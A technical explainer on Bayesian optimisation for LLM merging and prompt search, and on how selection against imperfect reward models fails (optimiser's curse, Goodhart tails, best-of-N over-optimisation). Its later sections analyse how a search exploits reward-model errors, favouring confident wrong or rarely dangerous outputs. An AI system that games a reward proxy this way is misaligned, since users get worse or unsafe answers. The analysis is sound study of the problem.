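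The search measures progress by hypervolume. For two goals, this is the total area covered by rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to the scores of each variant found so far. Suppose the reference point is 0.3 for instructions and 0.6 for maths. One variant scores 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. Their rectangles have areas of 0.05 and 0.08 and overlap by 0.04, so together they cover 0.09. A new variant that scores 0.75 on both goals would add 0.0025, and one that scores 0.7 on both would add nothing. Each goal has its own Gaussian process, and the acquisition rule picks the λ with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, which extends expected improvement to several goals.

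Agarwal and colleagues tested this method, MOBO-Merge, on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They merged an instruction model with a maths model, and in some tests added a third model for code. All the scores came from labelled benchmarks. They ran the search on 30% of each benchmark and used the other 70% to test the variants on the resulting Pareto front.

The experiments compared three ways of merging models. Linear merging uses one weight per model. TIES drops the smallest parameter changes and resolves cases where the models change the same parameter in opposite directions. Block-wise merging sets separate weights for four groups of layers. The table gives the average hypervolume over ten runs for Llama on the 70% of the data that the search had not used. Values are comparable only between merges of the same number of models.

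| Llama merge | Settings | MOBO-Merge | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, linear | 1 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Two models, TIES | 4 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| Two models, block-wise | 4 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| Three models, linear | 2 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Three models, TIES | 6 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Three models, block-wise | 8 | 0.063 | 0.029 |

With one setting, 100 random tries cover the range well, so a surrogate hardly helps. It helps much more with four or more settings. The Qwen results follow the same pattern with smaller gains of up to 27%, and random search did slightly better on the two-model linear merge. MOBO-Merge beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons.

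The comparison slightly favours MOBO-Merge because it had 100 guided trials plus 4 to 18 starting points, while random search had 100 trials in total. In the three-model block-wise merge, MOBO-Merge's hypervolume was more than twice that of random search, and 18 extra trials are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The extra test on unused questions matters because the search can adapt to the questions it uses. The search used about 49 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the coding benchmark, so solving one more raised the score by about two points. A setting could therefore look better because it happened to suit one or two problems.

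### Searching over system prompts

System prompts are text, so the search needs a numerical description of them. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to produce one for each task. In their method, ReElicit, the model is given the prompts tried so far with their scores, and it proposes a few features that might explain the differences in score, such as how strictly a prompt fixes the answer format. The model then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without access to the scores.

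A Gaussian process predicts scores from these ratings, and the acquisition rule picks a promising combination, such as 0.8 on step-by-step reasoning and 0.7 on strict formatting. The language model writes a prompt to match and rates it. If the prompt gets only 0.4 for formatting, the language model revises it. The features can change in each round as more scores come in. Using named features avoids the high-dimensional embeddings that make text hard to search, but it depends on the language model naming features that affect the score.

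Lin and colleagues at Meta designed the method for cases where developers see only one overall number for each system prompt, such as the task completion rate from a long user trial. Their experiments used accuracy on labelled benchmarks instead. A larger Llama model wrote the system prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 or 500 questions under each one. Each search had 30 evaluations, in six batches of five.

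Across ten tasks, each run 30 times, ReElicit matched or beat each of four rival methods in 78% to 85% of comparisons. The rivals also used a language model to write prompts, but had no surrogate. ReElicit had or tied for the highest average score on five tasks, and its largest lead was 4.9 points, on a logic task. On the other five, it trailed the leader by 0.1 to 2.4 points, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. Choosing features at random instead of with the acquisition rule caused one of the largest drops in performance, so the language model alone doesn't explain the results.

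The reported score is for the best of 30 prompts, measured on the same questions the search used to pick it, so it is probably higher than the prompt would get on new questions. All the methods benefit from this, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single score. But a two-point lead on a 250-question task is only five questions, and a more effective search may be better at finding prompts that suit those particular questions.

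### Thompson sampling over reference models

A search can also choose between models during training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a reference model limits how far training moves the language model. The reference is normally the language model's starting version, but developers could use a stronger model, or several. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters and used Thompson sampling to choose among seven reference models with up to 14 billion parameters.

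Each reference has a Beta distribution for its success rate, with both parameters starting at 5 or both at 10. Thompson sampling picks the reference for each training step. The method then measures how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability per token on a random sample of labelled preference pairs. If this accuracy rises after the step, the reference is credited with a success, and otherwise with a failure.

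This did better than the earlier formulas for weighting several references. But training with a single fixed reference did better still on both datasets, for six of the seven possible references.

The feedback was probably too weak. One training step barely changes a model, and accuracy stayed the same after roughly 30% to 40% of steps or more. On one dataset, training had 100 steps, or about 14 per reference if spread evenly. With starting counts of 5 successes and 5 failures, a success rate estimated from 14 tries has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so differences of a few percentage points would be too small to detect reliably. Wu and Echarghaoui found little relation between the final estimates and how well each reference worked on its own.

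The method also assumes that each reference has a stable success rate, but the model changes with every step, so a reference that helps early may not help later. Most of the references worked about equally well alone, so even a perfect choice would have gained little. Thompson sampling might be more useful with references that differ more in quality. The experiments were also small, with three runs on one dataset and five on the other.

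### When agreement stands in for correctness

*Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tune a merge when no labelled questions are available. The method starts from two versions of a maths model, one fine-tuned on worked solutions and one trained by reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks. Fine-tuning's changes are about 30 times as large overall as reinforcement learning's, and the two versions change about 45% of the weights in opposite directions. To reduce this conflict, the method keeps only the largest 30% of each version's changes and scales up the remaining changes to restore the original overall size. It then searches for two merging coefficients between 0 and 2.

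For each of 64 unlabelled questions, the merged model writes several answers. The score is the share that agree with the most common one:

agreement = (number of samples with the most common answer) / (number of samples).

The search runs 100 trials to maximise the average agreement. Its surrogate, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, models where good and bad settings lie instead of predicting the score directly.

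A model whose answers agree is often correct, because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. But a model that repeats the same invalid answer every time also has perfect agreement. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to a text and tends to rise when a merge damages the model. They considered only settings on the Pareto front of high agreement and low perplexity. With the Qwen maths models, perplexity hardly varied, so they took the setting with the highest agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, high agreement sometimes came with worse perplexity, so they chose a compromise between the two.

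Perplexity can detect a broken model, but not one that is fluent and consistently wrong. Suppose one merge gets a problem right in three of five samples and gives different wrong answers in the other two, so its agreement is 0.6. Another merge makes the same algebra mistake in all five samples, so its agreement is 1.0, and its perplexity is normal. The search would rank the second merge higher on this problem, and drawing more samples would not correct the mistake.

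In this case the proxy did no visible harm. On six maths benchmarks with known answers, the merged model averaged 49.3%, compared with 44.1% and 45.5% for the two models it combined. A model trained by both methods in sequence scored 48.2%. The search took 20 GPU hours, while the training methods that combine the two kinds of learning took more than 600.

Most of the gain came from merging rather than from the search. With the same pruning and both weights set to 1, the merge scored 48.7%, so tuning added 0.6 points. That improvement depended on how Yuan and colleagues chose the 64 tuning questions. They used 32 easy and 32 moderately hard ones, judging difficulty by how consistently the original models answered them. When they picked the questions at random, the tuned merge scored 48.0%, less than the untuned one.

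### What an average reward-model score hides

None of these five studies uses a learned reward model to guide the search. The work on checkpoints, multi-objective merging and system prompts uses labelled benchmarks, and the work on reference models uses labelled preference pairs. The merge of fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained weights uses agreement and perplexity. The five studies show that Bayesian optimisation can tune a few settings efficiently, but they don't measure what happens when a reward model's average score guides the search.

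Such a search would maximise

average score(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the variant's answer to prompt xᵢ. Because every variant answers the same prompts, the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores cancels out when the search compares averages.

Averaging scores across prompts doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one variant. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. If one of the models in a merge rarely expresses doubt, giving it more weight could raise the score on nearly every prompt without making the answers more accurate.

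A variant can also have a high average score despite rare bad outputs, even when the reward model scores those outputs correctly. Suppose one variant scores 2.0 on each of 1,000 prompts. Another scores 2.1 on 995 prompts and −10 on the other five, where it gives dangerous advice. The second variant's average is about 2.04, so the search ranks it higher. The surrogate's uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures how precisely the average is estimated, not how much scores vary between prompts.

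Often none of the evaluation prompts will trigger the failure. If a variant fails on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no failures, and a set of 64 has a 94% chance. After release, the same variant would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

Lin and colleagues warn that their method could improve scores on a poorly chosen metric while weakening safety or fairness that the metric doesn't measure. They recommend human review, tests on held-out data and separate results for safety-relevant cases. A multi-objective search could also minimise the number of serious failures as a separate objective, so that a small gain in average score could not hide them. That would require prompts likely to cause such failures and a way to recognise the failures without relying on the same reward model.

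## Why does stronger selection by an imperfect reward model stop helping?

When a search tries more candidates, the highest score it finds goes up. The winner's true reward usually goes up too at first, but by less, and beyond some point it can go down. Random errors alone can make the winner's true reward lower than its score. A wider search will return worse outputs than a narrower one only if the errors have some further property, such as a few being enormous or the largest falling on the worst outputs.

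### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that picking the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

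The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. The original paper overstated how quickly it shrinks because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart (originally 0.22) and 0.21 when they are two apart (originally 0.05). In the second case, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option on average.

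The same thing happens in best-of-N. Suppose each draft's score is its true reward plus an error,

r̂ = r* + e,

where r* and e are independent standard normals. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 independent standard normals averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. To find the winner's true reward, note that r* and e have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way. If all we know is their sum, we have no reason to expect either to be larger, so on average each accounts for half:

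E[r* | r̂] = r̂/2.

The winner's true reward therefore averages about 1.8, which is half its score, and the other half is error. If the error has a different variance from r*, the average share of the score due to r* is Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(e)).

| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
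| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and true reward widens with each row of the table, but the true reward never falls. A user with enough compute to generate 10,000 drafts should still prefer them to 100. With errors like these, the only reason to stop generating drafts is the compute they require.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author co-wrote a paper with much the same hierarchical Bayesian approach a year after theirs. In the example, the remedy halves every score. The winning draft's predicted value is then 1.8, which matches its actual value, so the disappointment is gone. However, the ranking doesn't change, so the same draft still wins.

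The correction changes the choice only if the reward model is less reliable for some drafts than for others. For example, a draft that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1.5, while one that scores 3.4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true reward of only 0.85. This is one argument for penalising uncertainty, though doing so requires knowing which scores are unreliable.

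### Rare, large errors

Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 drafts in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining draft contains something that the reward model overrates so much that the draft beats any ordinary one. The best ordinary draft wins only if none of the N drafts is overrated, which has probability 0.999^N. The table gives the winner's average true reward when overrated drafts are of average quality (true reward 0) and when they are bad (true reward −2).

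| Drafts | Chance that an overrated draft wins | True reward if overrated drafts are average | True reward if they are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | −2.00 |

In this case, if the overrated drafts are average, the true reward peaks at about 130 drafts and then falls back to its starting point. If they are bad, it peaks at about 80 drafts and then falls far below its starting point. Yet this reward model is almost perfect by ordinary measures. A developer who checked 100 random drafts would have a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

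Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as under the reference model. An error that affects one draft in a million therefore hardly matters at N = 100 but begins to matter when N reaches the hundreds of thousands.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when it holds. In most of their cases, as in the first example, the measure is the goal plus an independent error. They model optimisation as keeping only the candidates whose measured value exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

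Comparing a draft that has a true reward of 1 with one that has a true reward of 0 shows why stronger selection stops helping. To reach a threshold of 10 on the reward model's score, the first draft needs an error of at least 9 and the second needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times as likely the first draft is to reach the threshold.

| Error distribution | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 20 |
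|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | 310 million |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(e > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.17 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours the good draft. With exponential errors, its advantage stays the same, so raising the threshold stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, its advantage disappears as the threshold rises, because an error of 20 is nearly as likely as an error of 19. Drafts that reach a high threshold are then close to a random sample in quality.

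El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results that match this pattern. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates goes to zero extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal reaches a plateau. When the goal is uniform and the error follows a power law, the goal first rises, then falls sharply, and ends up at the average it would have without selection.

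When the measure's error has a power-law tail, even a high correlation between measure and goal does little to prevent strong selection from causing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for a goal with a limited range. When the goal also had a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, their calculations showed harm only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure remains an excellent guide.

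### Errors that depend on quality

All these results, except the version with bad overrated drafts, assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the quality of the draft. But Fein and colleagues found that learned reward models tend to overrate wrong answers that sound confident, so selecting for a large error can also select for a low true reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They begin with normal distributions, where the true reward has variance a, the error has variance b, and the covariance between them is c. For a high threshold m on the score, the average true reward of the selected drafts is approximately

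m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This fraction is always positive if the true reward varies more than the error, so a higher threshold gives better drafts whatever the covariance. It can be negative only if the error varies more than the true reward and is strongly negatively correlated with it. In that case, selecting for higher scores lowers the true reward from the start. Because the fraction doesn't change with m, correlated normal errors can't make the true reward rise and then fall. That can happen only if the relation between score and true reward changes at higher scores.

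Their other example has this property. The true reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors are much more likely when it is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Overall, the errors follow a power law, with the chance of an error above x proportional to 1/x^k. The average true reward of drafts that score above m shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^k, so doubling m cuts it to a quarter if k = 2 and to an eighth if k = 3. The average falls faster with the thinner tail (k = 3) because its large errors occur almost exclusively on the very worst drafts. Tail thickness is therefore a poor guide to how harmful stronger selection will be unless one also knows which drafts have the large errors.

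El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the reward model's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. The error distribution differs only in its tail, which is slightly thicker for worse candidates. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected candidates falls without limit. A developer who sorted validation data by quality and checked the mean and spread of the errors in each group would probably miss the problem.

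### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

To compare searches of different strength, researchers often use the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-N it has a simple formula, which follows from the ranks of the drafts. A random draft's rank u has a density of 1 between 0 and 1. The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), and log u averages −1/N for the winner. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

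KL = E[log(N·u^(N−1))] = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 3.6 for 100 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. Once N is large, multiplying the number of drafts by ten adds about 2.3.

The formula is exact if no two different texts get the same score and each text has a negligible probability, and it is an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the reference model gives one of two answers with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of the higher-scoring one. The divergence then can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 for any N, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100. If the reward model gives every draft the same score and the system breaks ties at random, the true divergence is zero. The formula can be far too high for one-word answers. It is very nearly exact for long answers unless many scores tie, because a model hardly ever repeats a long answer word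 for word.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty in training can fail completely to limit the damage from reward errors when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose the reward model's errors follow P(e > t) = 1/t³, and training raises the probability of an error above t to 5/t. With t = 1,000, the model now produces an output overrated by more than 1,000 once in 200 answers. The average score rises by at least 5, because 1,000 × 5/1,000 = 5, and the KL divergence is about 0.07. With t = 1,000,000, such extreme errors appear once in 200,000 answers. The average score still rises by at least 5, but the divergence drops to 0.00014. With a larger t and a different number in place of 5, training can reach any average score at any divergence above zero,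 while the quality of nearly every answer stays the same.

This cannot happen when the errors are light-tailed, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in the average score. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Best-of-N is also much less exposed to this problem. In the example with t = 1,000, training made the overrated outputs five million times as likely, and best-of-N would need at least five million drafts to do the same.

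Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. It was less clear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They also ran an optimiser that searches directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above the average and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a large divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model.

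This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but only indirectly, because the evidence concerns scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. They also point out that the extreme low-divergence solutions are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them.

### The measured rise and fall

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it carefully by replacing human raters with a gold reward model. This was a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons, and used these to select outputs. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are now mainly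 of historical interest.

For best-of-N, the average gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

and α and β are constants for each reward model. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence.

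With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 drafts. The gain falls back to zero at a divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion drafts. Best-of-N passes its peak at a practical N, but reaching its worst losses would take far too many drafts to generate. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to a divergence of 25.

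Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment with N up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt in their experiments asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten drafts, the small reward model's top choice was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, its top choice was an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher, at 0.90, but which had a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, the top choice was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge.

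Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between score and gold reward to the optimiser's curse, which lowers α. They note that independent normal errors can't explain a gold reward that falls while the score rises. They think β mainly reflects errors on outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. This fits their finding that β fell smoothly as reward models got larger.

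Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β log d), and used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain or loss. A divergence of 10 therefore represents a different amount of optimisation for each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. A KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

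Training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address that gap. They ask how much true reward selection can gain when the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

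√(min{K, log M}).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the system could gain from more selection. If log M is smaller, the comparisons don't contain enough information for more selection to help.

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large set of possible texts, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each text is a suitable answer with probability p. Raters compare M pairs of texts, which someone picked without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. For any way of using the data, the average gain over the reference model is then at most

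σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the bound that depends on K applies even when every reward is known. For best-of-100, where K is 3.6, it limits the gain to 2.7σ. A perfect reward model achieves 2.5σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

The part with M comes from counting texts. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM are suitable for a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other suitable text, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is therefore the best of about 2pM texts, and the highest of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

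By this bound, the comparisons could support best-of-100 once about 18 of them are relevant to the prompt (pM ≈ 18), and best-of-10,000 once about 1,800 are. The required number grows in proportion to N.

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large K and M, a system can achieve at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper bound on the gain. The system compares every pair in a set of √(2M) texts, so 300,000 comparisons would cover about 775 texts. If raters always prefer the text with the higher reward, these comparisons reveal the full ranking, and the system can pick the highest-ranked text that suits the prompt. If raters are noisy, the system ranks texts by their share of wins, and the same result holds with enough comparisons.

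In this theory, selecting harder can stop helping but can't reduce true reward on average, because the reward model in the proof assigns each text its expected true reward given the data. This is the kind of corrected estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. Any decline must come from the difference between this ideal and the reward model that developers actually train. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation without any attainable gain.

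A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series provided the gold reward. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding prompts to enlarge the training set. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of N.

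They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of f, with a and b as free constants. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. Tilting is the alternative to best-of-N. It reweights a fixed pool of answers to imitate ideal training with a KL penalty.

| Reward model and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
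| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all settings, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation with exact labels and 95% to 96% with noisy ones, where about a third of the labels were flipped. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because over this range of M the two are almost linear functions of each other and, with two free constants, fit almost equally well. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the larger models with exact labels, but not for the 0.6-billion-parameter models.

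If the gain is proportional to √(log M), making ten times as many comparisons adds little. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 17%, from 30,000 to 300,000 by 11%, and from 300,000 to three million by 9%. These percentages would change with the fitted constant a and with p, because the theory depends on the number of relevant comparisons, but in every case each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If only 1% of comparisons are relevant, for example, going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 18%.

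Adding comparisons changes the appropriate amount of selection more than it changes the gain. The number of drafts, N, that M comparisons can support grows at a rate between √M and M, depending on whether one uses the upper bound or the construction that approaches it. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer could therefore use roughly three to ten times as many drafts.

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. One is that true rewards are independent, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about a near-copy, but real reward models work by generalising between similar texts. Another is that rewards are normally distributed. Gold rewards leaned towards low values for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, though the good fits suggest that this doesn't matter much. The raters were simulated, as in the earlier studies, so the results don't account for differences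 between the gold model and people. The researchers also found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. The reward model's own score can't show where the peak is because it keeps rising afterwards.

Finally, the theory assumes that nobody uses early answers to decide which pairs to compare next, so it doesn't cover active methods such as infomax. Gao and colleagues made a rough calculation of what fresh comparisons might add during reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model k times, α and β stay the same each time, and the distances d add up, the final gold reward increases by β·d·log k. The gain comes entirely from reducing the loss term, while the optimiser's curse, which acts through α, remains. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the steps between retrainings become very short.

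## Does a more efficient search reduce or increase the harm from reward-model errors?

A more efficient search reaches a given score with fewer queries. That can only help if the reward model's errors are small for every possible output, but if the model badly overrates some outputs, the search may find them sooner.

### Certainty about the wrong quantity

In the earlier example, a draft's score is its true reward plus an error, r̂ = r* + e, where r* and e are independent standard normals. Before the search scores the draft, r* has a standard deviation of 1. The score reveals the sum of r* and e but not their separate values, so the standard deviation of r* drops only to √0.5, or about 0.71. Repeating the query doesn't reduce it further. The surrogate's standard deviation for the draft falls to zero after the first query, because it measures uncertainty only about r̂.

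Scores for other drafts don't show whether a high score reflects quality or a reward-model error either. Suppose confident answers score 0.5 higher than hedged answers with the same content. Either confidence makes an answer better or the reward model overrates it, and a search that queries only the reward model gets the same scores in both cases.

Regret guarantees have the same limit, because they measure regret in the scores the search observes. Suppose a correct draft has a score and a true reward of 0.9, while a confident wrong draft has a score of 1.0 and a true reward of 0.2. A search that always returned the correct draft would have a regret of 0.1 per round, and a search with zero regret would always return the wrong draft.

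### When the reward model is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the score is within ε of the true reward for every possible output. Let ŷ be the output with the highest score and y* the output with the highest true reward. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε

≥ r̂(y*) − ε

≥ r*(y*) − 2ε.

The middle line holds because no output scores higher than ŷ, and the other two use the limit on the error. ŷ is therefore at most 2ε worse than the true best output. If the search stops at an output whose score is η below the maximum, the same steps give a loss of at most 2ε + η. With ε = 0.05, a search that stops 0.2 below the maximum could lose up to 0.3, while a perfect search could lose up to 0.1. A more efficient search reduces η without changing ε, so in this case it lowers the bound on the loss.

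The guarantee is weak because ε must bound the error on every possible output, while developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on ordinary drafts. If the score is within 0.05 of the true reward for 999 drafts in 1,000 and 3 points too high for the other one, ε is 3 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 6.

A closer look at the proof shows that only two errors matter:

loss ≤ [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)] + [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)].

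The only reward-model errors that cause harm are overrating the chosen output, ŷ, and underrating the best one. Because of the optimiser's curse, the reward model is more likely to overrate ŷ than to overrate a random draft.

A scoring bias can appear strongly at the top of a ranking. In a drug-screening project, *Cache* (2025) ranked a very large library of compounds with RosettaLigand, a program that estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein. Of the 10,000 top-ranked compounds investigated, 6,117 contained a tetrazole, a nitrogen-rich ring that the program seems biased towards. The share was lower further down the list, so a check of mid-ranking compounds would have made the bias look much smaller.

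An exploration bonus can lead a search towards outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately, because it favours candidates unlike those already scored. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.80 ± 0.05 for an ordinary draft and 0.40 ± 0.30 for a strange one that switches language halfway through. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the ordinary draft gets 0.90 and the strange one gets 1.00, so the search picks the strange one for the reward model to score. The raters whose choices trained the reward model probably saw few drafts like it, so the reward model's score for it is less reliable.

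The effect of a reward-model error depends on its direction. If a draft's score is too low, the search wastes one query and moves away, perhaps from a good idea. A score that is too high leads to more queries in the same area, because the surrogate raises its predictions for similar drafts and the search then tries them.

### Searching with a misspecified surrogate

The regret guarantees also assume that the surrogate can represent the function it is learning. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, work out what happens when this is only approximately true. In one version of their problem, the search wants the maximum of a smooth function g, but each measurement of candidate c returns

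g(c) + m(c) + noise, with |m(c)| ≤ ε.

The distortion m is unknown and fixed, so repeated measurements don't average it out. Bogunovic and Krause don't discuss reward models, but their problem has the same form as search under an imperfect reward model if g is the true reward and m is the reward model's error. Regret on g is then the amount of true reward lost.

They prove that the average loss per round after T rounds is at most of the order of

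(B√γ_T + γ_T)/√T + ε√γ_T,

where B limits how rough g can be, and γ_T is the information limit from the earlier regret bounds. If γ_T grows slowly enough, the first part shrinks as the search goes on. The second part never does.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order ε. Bogunovic and Krause show this with a function that is zero everywhere except at a single point, so any search returns only zeros. A reward model that scores every draft 0.5 would have the same effect. If the true rewards lie between 0.4 and 0.6, ε is only 0.1, but no search can use the scores to tell the drafts apart.

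The extra factor √γ_T reflects how a surrogate carries errors from one candidate to another. Suppose a linear surrogate describes drafts by 100 features. The search has scored 100 drafts, each with a different feature at strength 1 and the rest at 0, and every score is 0.1 too high. For a new draft with all 100 features at strength 0.1, the prediction is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 too high, ten times the error in each score. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores every draft it considers, so its winner is always within 2ε of the best draft in the pool. A search that saves queries by predicting scores loses this guarantee for the drafts it doesn't score. Bogunovic and Krause cite an earlier proof that, for linear models with many options, the loss must grow with the square root of the number of features.

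Ordinary confidence intervals fail in this setting because the surrogate treats every deviation as noise. If the search scores one draft 400 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.10, the surrogate's standard deviation falls to about 0.005, even if every score is 0.05 too high. Bogunovic and Krause widen the interval in round t by

ε√(t/λ) · s(c),

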